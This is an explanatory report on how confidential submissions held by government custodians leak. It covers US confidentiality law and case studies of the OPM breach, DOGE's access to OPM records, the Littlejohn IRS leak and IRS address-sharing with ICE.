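# Leaks of confidential submissions held by regulators and oversight bodies

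## What regulators hold and how it gets out

Governments hold much information that the people and companies who supplied it would never publish. Tax authorities keep returns, bank supervisors keep examination files, medicines agencies keep manufacturing data, and personnel offices keep background checks of people who need security clearances. A *submission* is any non-public material that reaches a public body because a law or form requires it, or because the sender chooses to report something. A *custodian* is any organisation that holds a copy, including contractors and other agencies that receive it later. Custodians have lost submissions of every kind listed here. The problem now extends to artificial intelligence, because AI developers and their employees have begun to send incident reports, risk assessments and other safety reports to public bodies in the United States and Europe.

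Public bodies collect confidential information because the parties they regulate usually know more than they do and often have reasons to keep quiet. A company that has paid a ransom to hackers would rather its customers didn't know, while the next target would want to know how the hackers got in. A 2022 US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), makes reporting compulsory. *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was aiming to finish the rule that month. The rule obliges covered organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Companies already owe similar reports elsewhere, and Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on the "attention"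 that had gone into fitting the rules to existing requirements.

An agency cannot demand information it does not know exists, and some of what regulators most want comes voluntarily from senders who expect it to stay confidential. The American nuclear utilities' nonprofit safety institute, for instance, sent health and safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the dispute over their release, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1992 that agencies may withhold commercial information that a company volunteers and does not customarily publish. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act cites the Supreme Court's later reasoning to similar effect, that businesses need assurances about their proprietary information if they are to cooperate with federal programmes. On this view, a leak harms the sender and also reduces what the regulator is told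 afterwards. Judges have mostly reasoned about that reduction without measuring how large it is in practice.

### Content and identity

A leak can expose a submission's content, the identity of its sender, or both. The content may be a trade secret that helps a competitor, a description of a weakness that helps an attacker, or personal data that helps a blackmailer. Identity matters most when the sender is a person. An employee who reports an employer may suffer for it even if the report contains nothing of commercial value, and deleting the name may not help much if only a few people could have known the facts.

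Companies sometimes want to keep their names confidential too. The Department of Justice guide describes a 2015 ruling that let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of firms in a pilot security programme, because releasing the names alone could affect the firms commercially. But in 2023 the Washington appeals court held that the government had not shown how certain contractors' names were commercial information, and that the commercial consequences of releasing them were not enough to make them so.

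The leading case on individual informants is *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), which concerned people who had talked to the FBI. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Court accepted that a person can speak in confidence while knowing that a few others will hear of it, provided the person does not expect indiscriminate publication. But the Court refused to presume that every FBI source had spoken in confidence, and held that this depends on circumstances such as the crime and the source's relation to it. Someone who reports to an agency without a clear promise of confidentiality therefore depends on how a judge later interprets the situation.

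### Four routes out

A submission can leave its custodian by four routes.

*Intrusion* is a break-in by outsiders to the systems of the agency or a supplier. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a recent example at the Department of Homeland Security.

*A leak by an insider* occurs when an employee or contractor misuses authorised access, as when a contractor passed American tax records to journalists.

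*Onward sharing* occurs when the recipient deliberately passes a submission to another body, lawfully or not. A section of the U.S. Code on sharing cyber incident reports among federal agencies applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company that reports to one agency cannot assume that only that agency will read the report.

*Compelled disclosure* happens when a records request, a court or a legislature obliges the custodian to hand over material. For example, federal law makes it a crime for a bank examiner to reveal borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans without permission, but lifts the ban when a court or Congress orders disclosure.

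The routes overlap. A lawful transfer may put a copy on a server that an intruder later finds. Agencies also release material by mistake. In a 1993 case from Oregon, an official response to a records request accidentally included a secret chemical formula, and a judge ordered the recipient not to pass it on. Separating the routes is still useful because the law treats them very differently. An insider has accepted duties towards the custodian, and an agency that shares or releases a file is acting under rules, while an intruder has accepted no duties at all.

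### What US law forbids

The broadest criminal provision is 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which lawyers call the Trade Secrets Act. It covers federal officers and employees, people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents in antitrust investigations, and private-sector staff assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program. They may not disclose, without legal authority, information they learn through their work or from a report to the agency if it concerns trade secrets, processes, operations, finances or the identity of a person or firm. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed.

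The statute's list of people does not mention outsiders or the staff of ordinary contractors. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, a prosecutor must first prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, part of a database of federal prosecutions, showed two cases under section 1905 in fiscal year 2026 as of August. The low count could mean that officials rarely disclose confidential information, or that agencies rarely find out who did.

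The rules for tax records are stricter. Section 6103 of the tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, forbids disclosure of tax returns and "return information", which covers nearly everything the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds about a taxpayer. It binds federal and state officials, as well as local agencies and other recipients who have had access under particular provisions. Section 7213, *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, sets the criminal penalty and extends to contractors, their employees and people who have since left. Wilful disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and a federal employee convicted of it must also be dismissed.

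Section 6103 is strict about leaks but leaves much more room for authorised sharing. It forbids disclosure "except as authorized by this title", and the tax code authorises many transfers to other agencies.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company and that is privileged or confidential. For 45 years, courts read "confidential" narrowly. Under a 1974 ruling, an agency could generally withhold information it had required a company to submit only if it showed that release would impair the government's ability to obtain such information in the future or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

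The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release them. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group appealed instead. It won 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

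The words "at least" leave open whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice tells agencies to consider it anyway, and accepts that an assurance can be implied, for example by a long practice of keeping similar records private. If an agency announces that it will publish what it receives, such as in a notice on the form, the sender generally loses the claim to confidentiality by submitting the material.

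Two further limits matter for anyone reporting a safety problem. First, the information has to be commercial or financial, and the Department of Justice guide cites a 2013 ruling that harm to a company's reputation does not make a record commercial. Courts have disagreed about reports on a company's own compliance, which are perhaps the nearest thing in this case law to safety reports. In 2021 one judge treated reports that a bank had prepared under a settlement with prosecutors as commercial, while another was not persuaded that information about Volkswagen's compliance programme qualified. Second, courts now require agencies to show foreseeable harm from release. Judges in Washington require real damage to the submitter's business, of a kind that would discourage others from reporting, but a judge in California has held that the loss of privacy is harm enough.

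Exemption 4 permits agencies to withhold information but does not forbid them to release it, and it carries no penalty. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, prohibits release. The D.C. Circuit had long treated the Act as at least as broad as the exemption, so agencies generally had to withhold whatever exemption 4 allowed them to withhold. *Argus Leader* broadened the exemption, and the courts have not settled whether the Act still covers all of it.

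A separate law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), governs the security of agencies' computers. Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires the head of each agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach could cause. The duty extends to information that contractors hold on the agency's behalf. Agencies must test their controls at least once a year and notify Congress of any *major incident* within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. The section sets no fines or prison terms, but an agency head who neglects these duties can expect a critical report and hard questions at a hearing.

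FISMA leaves the meaning of "major incident" to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) defines it as an incident, or a breach of personal data, that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to the national security, foreign relations or economy of the United States, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety of its people. The White House list of memoranda shows no replacement through June 2026. Agencies decide case by case, but an incident always counts as major if someone accesses, removes, alters or deletes the personal data of 100,000 or more people without authorisation. An agency must tell CISA and OMB within one hour of deciding that an incident is major. For a breach of personal data, it must also send Congress a further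 report within 30 days of discovery, with an estimate of the number of people affected.

The fixed trigger is based on the number of people affected. The theft of one company's most valuable design from an agency's files may fall well short of it, and whether Congress hears of the theft then depends on the agency's own judgement of the harm. The shorter deadlines also depend on that judgement, because they run from the agency's conclusion rather than the first alert, and Young expressly allows some time to reach a conclusion. Even so, agencies appear to miss them. DiMolfetta reports, citing a person familiar with the Government Accountability Office's review of the Homeland Security hack, that the auditors expect to find that the department was late in telling Congress.

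These laws do little to stop a thief. Section 1905 does not apply to a hacker abroad, who is not an officer of the United States, and exemption 4 matters only when someone files a request. Computer-crime statutes forbid the break-in, but they deter only people whom the police can identify and bring to court. FISMA is the only one of the four laws that bears on whether an intruder gets in, and it relies on reports and hearings for enforcement. The confidentiality statutes are worth having because they discourage officials from talking and give senders a legal basis for opposing disclosure, but they are poor evidence that a file is safe. They are also American federal laws, and the state and European bodies that receive AI safety reports have their own rules.

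When a company sends a report to an agency, it keeps its own copy on the same systems, where the same employees can see it. The agency then holds a second copy, which it may pass to contractors or other agencies. For AI safety reports, the question is whether official reporting makes the contents or the reporter's name less likely to leak despite the extra copies, or whether it shifts the risk to organisations with weaker security than the sender's.

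## The theft of personnel and security clearance records from OPM, 2012 to 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the human resources agency of the US federal government. Between July 2014 and March 2015, intruders copied the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of those people.

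The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support it.

### What OPM held

Anyone who needs a US security clearance must complete Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and add what they find to the person's file. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the files often recorded whether a person had consulted a professional about their mental health, used illegal drugs or got into financial trouble through gambling.

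A person whose job requires a clearance must fill in the form or give up the job, and a deliberately false answer is a crime. Applicants cannot leave out embarrassing information or choose which agency keeps the file. The government asks for this information partly to learn what a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail, so the completed file is very useful to any such service that obtains it.

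The 21.5 million also included people who had submitted nothing themselves, such as spouses, whom the committee's staff called "related non-applicants". Others had left government, but OPM still had their files.

### Two intruders

Investigators traced the first known access to OPM's network to July 2012, based on malware they found only in 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) places the next evidence of activity in November and December 2013. OPM learned of the intrusion only on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, warned it that data was leaving its network.

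OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder, whom the committee's staff called Hacker X1, to learn what X1 wanted. While they watched, X1 took documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents would show an attacker how the systems were built and might contain account and machine names.

On 7 May 2014, while X1 was still under surveillance, a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials issued to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and created a back door without OPM noticing. Later that month OPM saw X1 load keylogging software onto the workstations of several database administrators. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, recalled in an account quoted by CBS News that "now the risk was becoming having them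 in too long". On 27 May OPM expelled X1 in an operation it called the "Big Bang", but X2 remained in the network.

In June X2 reached the servers that supported background investigations, and in July and August X2 copied the files. Also in July, in response to press reports, OPM acknowledged that someone had stolen material earlier in the year, but said that it included no personal information. In December X2 moved through OPM's network into a Department of the Interior data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and copied them. X2 copied the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015.

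OPM recognised the second intrusion on 15 April 2015, after a contractor in its security operations group noticed suspicious traffic involving opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered the domain a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, the alter ego of the comic-book hero Captain America.

On 23 April OPM decided that the loss of the personnel records was a major incident, and it told Congress on 30 April. It decided the same about the loss of the background investigation files on 20 May, and told Congress on 27 May. Both notices met the seven-day deadline, but OPM had taken five weeks from the April discovery to decide that the second loss was a major incident. The public heard of that loss on 9 July, about a year after X2 began copying the files.

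### Why the full loss is unknown

OPM began logging traffic in and out of the system that handled clearance applications only in March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*. A committee staffer said the United States will probably never know what the intruders touched during the roughly 17 months after July 2012. The published counts therefore reflect only what investigators could establish. The counts for personnel records and clearance records also overlap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawyers later sued OPM on behalf of federal workers, counts each person once and puts the total at 22.1 million, so about 3.6 million people must have had both kinds of record stolen.

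A source in the intelligence community suggested to Krebs on Security that intruders who could copy clearance files unnoticed for months might also have altered some. They could, for instance, have approved a person whom the government should have refused. Krebs had heard no good answer to this concern, but offered no evidence that any files had been altered.

Most observers blame hackers working with the Chinese government. The committee's staff linked the intrusions to two groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which security firms have tied to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, would say only that the attack came from overseas.

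### Why the intruders succeeded

The House Republicans called the theft "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" and based much of their case on warnings that OPM had received. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* recounted that inspectors had told OPM about potential security flaws as early as 2005. The OPM Office of the Inspector General (2018) had classed the agency's security governance as a material weakness or a significant deficiency, both formal ratings for serious failings, since fiscal year 2007.

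OPM's most consequential failing was probably its weak login security. At the time of the theft, 99 per cent of users needed only a password to enter its network, although federal rules had long required two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a smart card. OPM adopted this for remote logins in early 2015, after X2 had taken the investigation files and the personnel records. The committee's staff concluded that two-factor authentication would have stopped X2 from continuing to access the network.

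OPM also ran systems without current authorisation, the step at which a senior official reviews a system's security and formally accepts the remaining risk. One audit from the period found up to 23 major systems operating without it. The auditors also found that OPM had no complete inventory of its servers and databases, which makes intrusions harder to detect.

OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, the least of the 24 agencies that the committee's staff compared. It had spent the same in each of the two previous years, when only the Small Business Administration spent less. OPM's spending came to about 33 cents a year for each person whose background investigation X2 stole. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* compared the $2 million that OPM spent on preventing attacks with $39 million at the Department of Agriculture,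 but cautioned that more money does not necessarily buy better security. The comparison is also a little unfair because OPM was much smaller than most of the departments on the list, though the number of employees is a poor guide to what an agency should spend on security if it holds files on a large part of the country's past and present workforce.

The House Oversight Committee's report concludes that basic controls and faster use of better tools could have delayed the theft, reduced it or "potentially prevented" it. The committee's online summary goes further, stating that the breach "was preventable". The evidence supports the report's more careful conclusion. Activity connected with the stolen records began in December 2013, five months before X2 used the KeyPoint credentials, and investigators never fully established how the attackers first got in. Two-factor authentication would have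 blocked the login that investigators did identify, but it is unknown whether X2 had another way in.

Cummings objected that the Republicans had said too little about contractors in their report. In a 21-page memo to his Democratic colleagues, he pointed out that the attackers had used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements in the network. He considered inadequate security requirements for government contractors the most significant deficiency the investigation had uncovered. He also thought the report was unfair to Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded before the investigation started.

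The two explanations are compatible. The credentials belonged to a contractor, and they worked because OPM required only a password to log in. But Cummings had identified a weakness that better management inside OPM could only partly have fixed. In June 2014 the attackers also planted malware on one of KeyPoint's web servers, and OPM had little control over how KeyPoint ran its machines. The personnel records were in another department's data centre. OPM was responsible for all of this material, but its safety also depended on the security of other organisations.

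### What pooling did to the victims

OPM carried out background investigations for much of the government, so an intruder in its network could steal files from dozens of agencies at once. At a House Oversight Committee (2015) hearing that June, a member read out a letter from the Federal Law Enforcement Officers Association, which represented some 28,000 current and retired officers from more than 65 agencies. The association wrote that officers' lives and their families' safety were now in danger.

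Pooling the records even exposed people who were not in them. The CIA did its own background checks, so its officers did not appear in OPM's records. Anyone who held those records could compare them with a list of the diplomats at an American embassy and look for missing names. Krebs on Security, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the American embassy in Beijing mainly for this reason. A thief with only a small sample of the files could not have done this, because a diplomat's file might simply have been outside the sample.

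Pooling clearance files is reasonable only if spending on protection rises with the value of the files. Sixty-five small stores would have offered sixty-five targets, many of them in agencies with almost no security specialists, and a central store can in principle be much better protected. But OPM's spending on protection had not kept up with the value of its files, so the government had created an unusually valuable target without the defences that would have justified pooling them.

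The people in the files could not inspect OPM's systems or move their records elsewhere, and most did not know that the agency kept failing its audits. Officials who did know were under little pressure to act. Michael Esser, OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, testified in June 2015 that many of those who had run the agency's technology over the years had no background in it, and that OPM had disciplined nobody over the failed audits, according to an Associated Press report carried by R&D World (2015). Seymour resigned in February 2016, well over a year after the files were stolen.

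The remedies the government could offer victims did not match the harm. OPM signed a $20 million contract for credit monitoring and identity protection for the first 4.2 million people, nearly three times its yearly spending on cybersecurity. Congress later required that victims receive ten years of identity protection, instead of the three first planned, and $5 million in liability insurance. These services help against fraud, but they do much less for an official whose debts or psychiatric history are known to a foreign intelligence service, and they cannot replace stolen fingerprints.

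### Repairs and the lawsuit

In June 2016 OPM told the committee that it had introduced two-factor authentication for all users, restricted remote access to government-owned computers and installed software to stop sensitive data from leaving the network. The government also gave responsibility for clearances to a new National Background Investigations Bureau and put the Defense Department in charge of the bureau's systems.

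Nextgov's *After Huge Hack, OPM Still Hasn't Learned Its Lesson* (2017) reported that the Government Accountability Office found OPM still behind on limiting access to only the employees who needed it, on two-factor logins and on checking its contractors' security. In 2019 the inspector general gave OPM the second-lowest possible security rating and warned that the agency might be unable to restore its systems after a disaster, according to Government Executive (2019).

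By November 2025, OPM had strong multi-factor authentication in place, according to its Office of the Inspector General (2025). OPM still lacked a complete list of its software, partly because it had cancelled the project meant to produce one.

Victims sued OPM and KeyPoint, and the case ended in 2022 with a $63 million settlement, equal to less than $3 for each person in the stolen files. The settlement covered only people who could show that they had lost money or time because of the theft.

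### DOGE's access to OPM records

The next dispute over OPM's files was about access that the agency itself granted. In January 2025 it began giving staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration initiative then led by Elon Musk, access to systems holding records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. Twenty people received administrative-level permissions without completing the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026).

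Federal workers and their unions sued in New York on 11 February 2025. A week later their lawyers filed as an exhibit a printout of the House Oversight Committee's web page on the 2015 theft. The case depended on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts when an agency can disclose personal records without the person's consent but lets it share them with its own employees who need them for their work. The government argued that the people with access were OPM employees. The workers argued that OPM had disclosed the records to DOGE, which would count as onward sharing in this report.

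In a preliminary ruling in June 2025, Judge Denise Cote sided with the workers and blocked the access while the case continued. She called the access "a breach of law and of trust" in an opinion quoted by FedScoop. But a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to lift a similar order covering OPM, the Treasury and the Department of Education, according to Fox News' *DOGE scores win on appeal as court rejects labor union challenge*.

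The government then asked the court to dismiss the New York case, arguing that the problem had gone away. OPM said that only five DOGE staff still worked at the agency, none had access to the workers' data, and it had adopted new security measures. Cote refused because the agency could abandon those measures once the suit was over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. She held that there was still some chance of a repeat even though the temporary DOGE organisation had closed in July 2026.

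On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had violated two provisions of the Privacy Act, one that restricts the disclosure of records and another that requires agencies to keep them secure (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026). She found no credible reason why modernising OPM's technology had required access to personal information, and wrote that the defendants "barely defend its legality" (quoted in Democracy Defenders Fund, *Big Win for Federal Workers*, 2026). The government won on a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority.

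OPM says it found no evidence that anyone extracted the data or shared it improperly. If so, the 2025 access exposed the records to more people but did not cause a leak like the one in 2014. The two-factor logins that OPM introduced after the theft did not protect against this access, because OPM itself had issued the accounts.

By late October 2026, Cote had not decided on a remedy and planned to ask both sides for their views, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The workers want her to order the deletion of any extracted data, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). They have also asked her to stop OPM from giving its own employees access to records merely because they might need them one day.

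## Taxpayer records disclosed by an IRS contractor and shared with immigration authorities

Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, stole the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans between 2018 and 2020 and passed them to journalists. In August 2025, the IRS itself sent the last known addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people living in the United States illegally. Section 6103, the confidentiality rule in the tax code, covered the records in both cases.

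### How Littlejohn took the records

Littlejohn took a job as a consultant to the IRS in 2017 so he could steal Trump's tax returns. He worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many government contracts. *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn*, a federal appeals court's opinion on his sentence, available on FindLaw, gives the fullest account of what he did.

Littlejohn's job gave him access to an IRS database, which he searched using broad terms to conceal his interest in Trump. The IRS had controls to detect large downloads and uploads from its devices. Littlejohn avoided them by uploading the records to a private website, according to the Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*. He then copied the files to a personal computer and several storage devices, including an iPod.

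Between August and October 2019 he gave Trump's tax information to the *New York Times*. He helped a reporter analyse it and later stole more to supplement it. The *Times* began publishing articles in September 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election.

By then Littlejohn had used the private website again, in July and August 2020, to take the records of about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and about 600 entities. In November he gave the records to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. ProPublica used data on at least 152 of these victims in about 50 articles and still has the unpublished records.

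To conceal the thefts, Littlejohn destroyed the virtual machines (simulated computers) he had used, in one case minutes after stealing a set of data. He also cancelled the website's registration and deleted almost all the files in his profile on his IRS laptop before handing it back.

Prosecutors charged Littlejohn on 29 September 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Charles E. Littlejohn*. He admitted that he had begun looking at Trump's information in 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The charge came about five years after he started and three years after the first articles. The department's announcements do not give the date investigators identified him, but nothing in them suggests that the IRS noticed the thefts as they happened.

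### The sentence and the limits of deterrence

In October 2023 Littlejohn pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax information without authorisation, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *IRS Contractor Pleads Guilty to Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*. Judge Ana Reyes told the lawyers she was "perplexed" by the single count, since prosecutors could have brought several charges and sought a much longer sentence.

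Littlejohn defended his motives but did not argue that his actions were legal. He said he had believed that Americans should be able to see a sitting president's tax returns before voting, and that taxpayers deserved to know how easily the richest people avoided tax. He had no criminal record and made no money from the leak, and 29 friends and relatives wrote to the judge on his behalf.

Reyes accepted that he had acted from "a genuine belief of doing the right thing", but held that targeting a sitting president was an attack on constitutional democracy "whatever the motivation". She also gave weight to the harm to the other victims. Some had described lost business and threats to their families, and the victims did not know whether ProPublica would publish more. In January 2024 she sentenced him to five years in prison, above the guideline range of a year to 18 months, and fined him $5,000.

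Littlejohn appealed, disputing, among other things, that his crime was politically motivated and that he had attacked democracy. The appeals court responded largely by citing his own statements, including his admission that he had undermined "the fragile faith that we place in the impartiality of our government institutions". It upheld the sentence, as Tillman reported in *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence* (July 2026).

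Reyes imposed the maximum sentence partly to deter other officials and contractors. The threat of prison had not stopped Littlejohn, who had received regular training over several years on protecting tax data and on the criminal penalties for disclosing it. His efforts to hide his searches and destroy evidence suggest that he took the threat seriously and changed his methods because of it. Background checks would probably not have helped either, because he had no past misconduct to find.

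Leddy and Shaw report in *Republicans Call for Harsher Data Leak Penalties; IRS Tightens Security* that Republican lawmakers responded with a bill to increase the penalties. A higher maximum would probably not have changed this case, because prosecutors already had enough possible charges to seek far more than five years, and Littlejohn had good reason to think that nobody would catch him. The IRS also said that it was tightening access to sensitive records, which is more promising because it reduces what an insider can take, whatever his motives.

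Criminal penalties may still prevent many leaks. Reyes called the scale of the crime "unparalleled in the IRS's history", so earlier employees and contractors with similar access had not done anything comparable. Fear of prison probably restrains people who are just curious or who might take a bribe, although nobody can count the leaks it has prevented. It is much less effective against someone who believes the public ought to see the records and takes a job to get them.

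### Late notices and lawsuits

The IRS began writing to victims only after Littlejohn's sentencing, more than four years after the leak, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to Send Hundreds More Data Breach Letters to Taxpayers* (2025). It first said the leak affected more than 70,000 people and companies. It later told Representative Jim Jordan that the number was 405,427, about 89 per cent of them businesses, according to Fox Business' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax returns also spilled info*.

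Fox Business could not establish why the number had grown so much. One possible reason is that a rich person's tax file names many partnerships and companies, each of which is a separate taxpayer. The IRS told Jordan that it had notified everyone, but in May 2025 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that 412 businesses and 22 individuals were still waiting for a letter.

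Many victims have sued. The tax code lets them claim $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, and some have added uncapped claims to seek more, according to Mondaq's *Littlejohn Notices Continue to Cause Big Headaches for Taxpayers*. A federal court in Maryland allowed one taxpayer to sue for invasion of privacy but rejected a claim of negligent supervision. A Texas company has brought a class action there against the IRS and Booz Allen. Senator Rick Scott of Florida, another victim, is suing Booz Allen for negligence. A judge let him narrow his Florida case to that claim after his claims against Littlejohn moved to another court, according to Law360's *Sen. Scott Can Trim Booz Allen Tax Info Leak Suit, Judge Says*.

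Trump's own suit was by far the largest. In January 2026 he, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion. They argued that each view of an article containing the leaked data was a separate $1,000 violation (Thomson Reuters, *Trump Ends $10B Legal Battle with IRS as DOJ Orders Settlement Fund*, 2026), so reaching $10 billion would take ten million views.

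By then Trump led the government he was suing, the first known case of its kind. A judge dismissed the suit at his request on 18 May, and the Justice Department announced a $1.7 billion "anti-weaponization fund" as part of a settlement (Michigan Public, *Judge dismisses Trump's IRS lawsuit, paving the way for a settlement*, 2026). In June the department refused a judge's request to certify that it had dropped the fund (Tillman, *DOJ rejects judge request to certify $1.8B fund nixed*, 2026). In July a federal judge ruled that Trump had sued in bad faith to manipulate the courts (Tillman, *Judge rules Trump IRS immunity deal has no 'basis in law'*, 2026).

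### The exception that ICE used

Congress made tax records confidential in 1976, after Watergate and White House attempts to harass people on an "enemies list". It also wrote the exceptions into the tax code, so presidents could no longer decide who saw the records. ICE relied on one of these exceptions, section 6103(i)(2), which covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

Under this exception, the IRS can give another agency information about a taxpayer that did not come from the taxpayer, such as a bank's report of interest paid. It generally cannot share information the taxpayer supplied. But for this purpose the law does not treat a person's name, address and taxpayer number as supplied by the taxpayer, even if they came from the tax return.

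The requesting agency has to meet several conditions:

- The agency's head or inspector general must ask in writing.
- The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law under investigation and the reason the information is relevant.
- The IRS may give the information only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.
- Those staff may use it only for that investigation.

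No judge has to approve the request. Asking for an address under these rules is odd because the request must already include one. The IRS used to refuse such requests and instructed staff in its manual that "Requests for addresses only are invalid." In 2017 it told the *Washington Post* that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE.

Many of the people affected had given the IRS their addresses to obey the law. Immigrants who cannot get a Social Security number can file returns using a tax identification number. Those who filed before 2025 did so while the IRS publicly refused to share tax data with ICE.

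### How the IRS came to send the addresses

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), ICE first asked the IRS in February 2025 for addresses, Social Security numbers, details of relatives and other data on about 700,000 people under deportation orders. An IRS official found that the request did not meet the legal requirements and refused it.

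In April the two agencies signed an agreement on how ICE should make such requests. It covered only addresses, and the main crime it named was failing to leave the country within 90 days of a deportation order. Several IRS officials quit because of the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

In June ICE asked for information on its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official said the main aim was to update the agency's own data. The IRS, now with a different legal reviewer, refused again. Among other faults in the request, ICE had not explained why each record mattered to a criminal investigation and had not promised to use the records only for such investigations.

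Within a week, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The same reviewer had told staff to send nothing until he approved it. Treasury officials then told the IRS to get approval from someone else, who gave it the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses, fewer than 4 per cent of those requested. ICE had named one employee as "personally and directly engaged" in all of the roughly 1.2 million investigations.

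The IRS also did little to check the request itself. For 42,695 of the addresses, it matched only the person's name and taxpayer number and did not compare ICE's address with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). It required only a five- or nine-digit number where the postcode should have been, and some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". A judge later observed that an address such as "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

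### What the courts decided

The government has a serious legal case and won the first appeals court ruling. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), immigrant groups argued that the exception did not allow the IRS to hand over addresses alone. The appeals court in Washington disagreed on 24 February 2026. It held that, under the law's plain terms, an address does not count as information supplied by the taxpayer, so the IRS must provide it in response to a valid request. It also held that the IRS's earlier view did not bind the court. This is a natural reading of the law, and critics who think Congress never intended bulk transfers of addresses can still ask Congress to change it.

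But the judges in *Centro* considered only the written agreement. They expressly declined to rule on anything the agencies had done after signing it.

The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit that helps people on low incomes with their taxes, sued over those actions. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly temporarily blocked the sharing. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law by failing to follow the exception's conditions and by abandoning its old policy without acknowledging or explaining the change. She read "personally and directly engaged" to exclude an employee who only passes information on to colleagues.

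The government replied that an officer can be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at an agency's data. This is reasonable up to a point, since detectives often start with a long list of names, but it is much less convincing when one person is said to be personally engaged in more than a million investigations.

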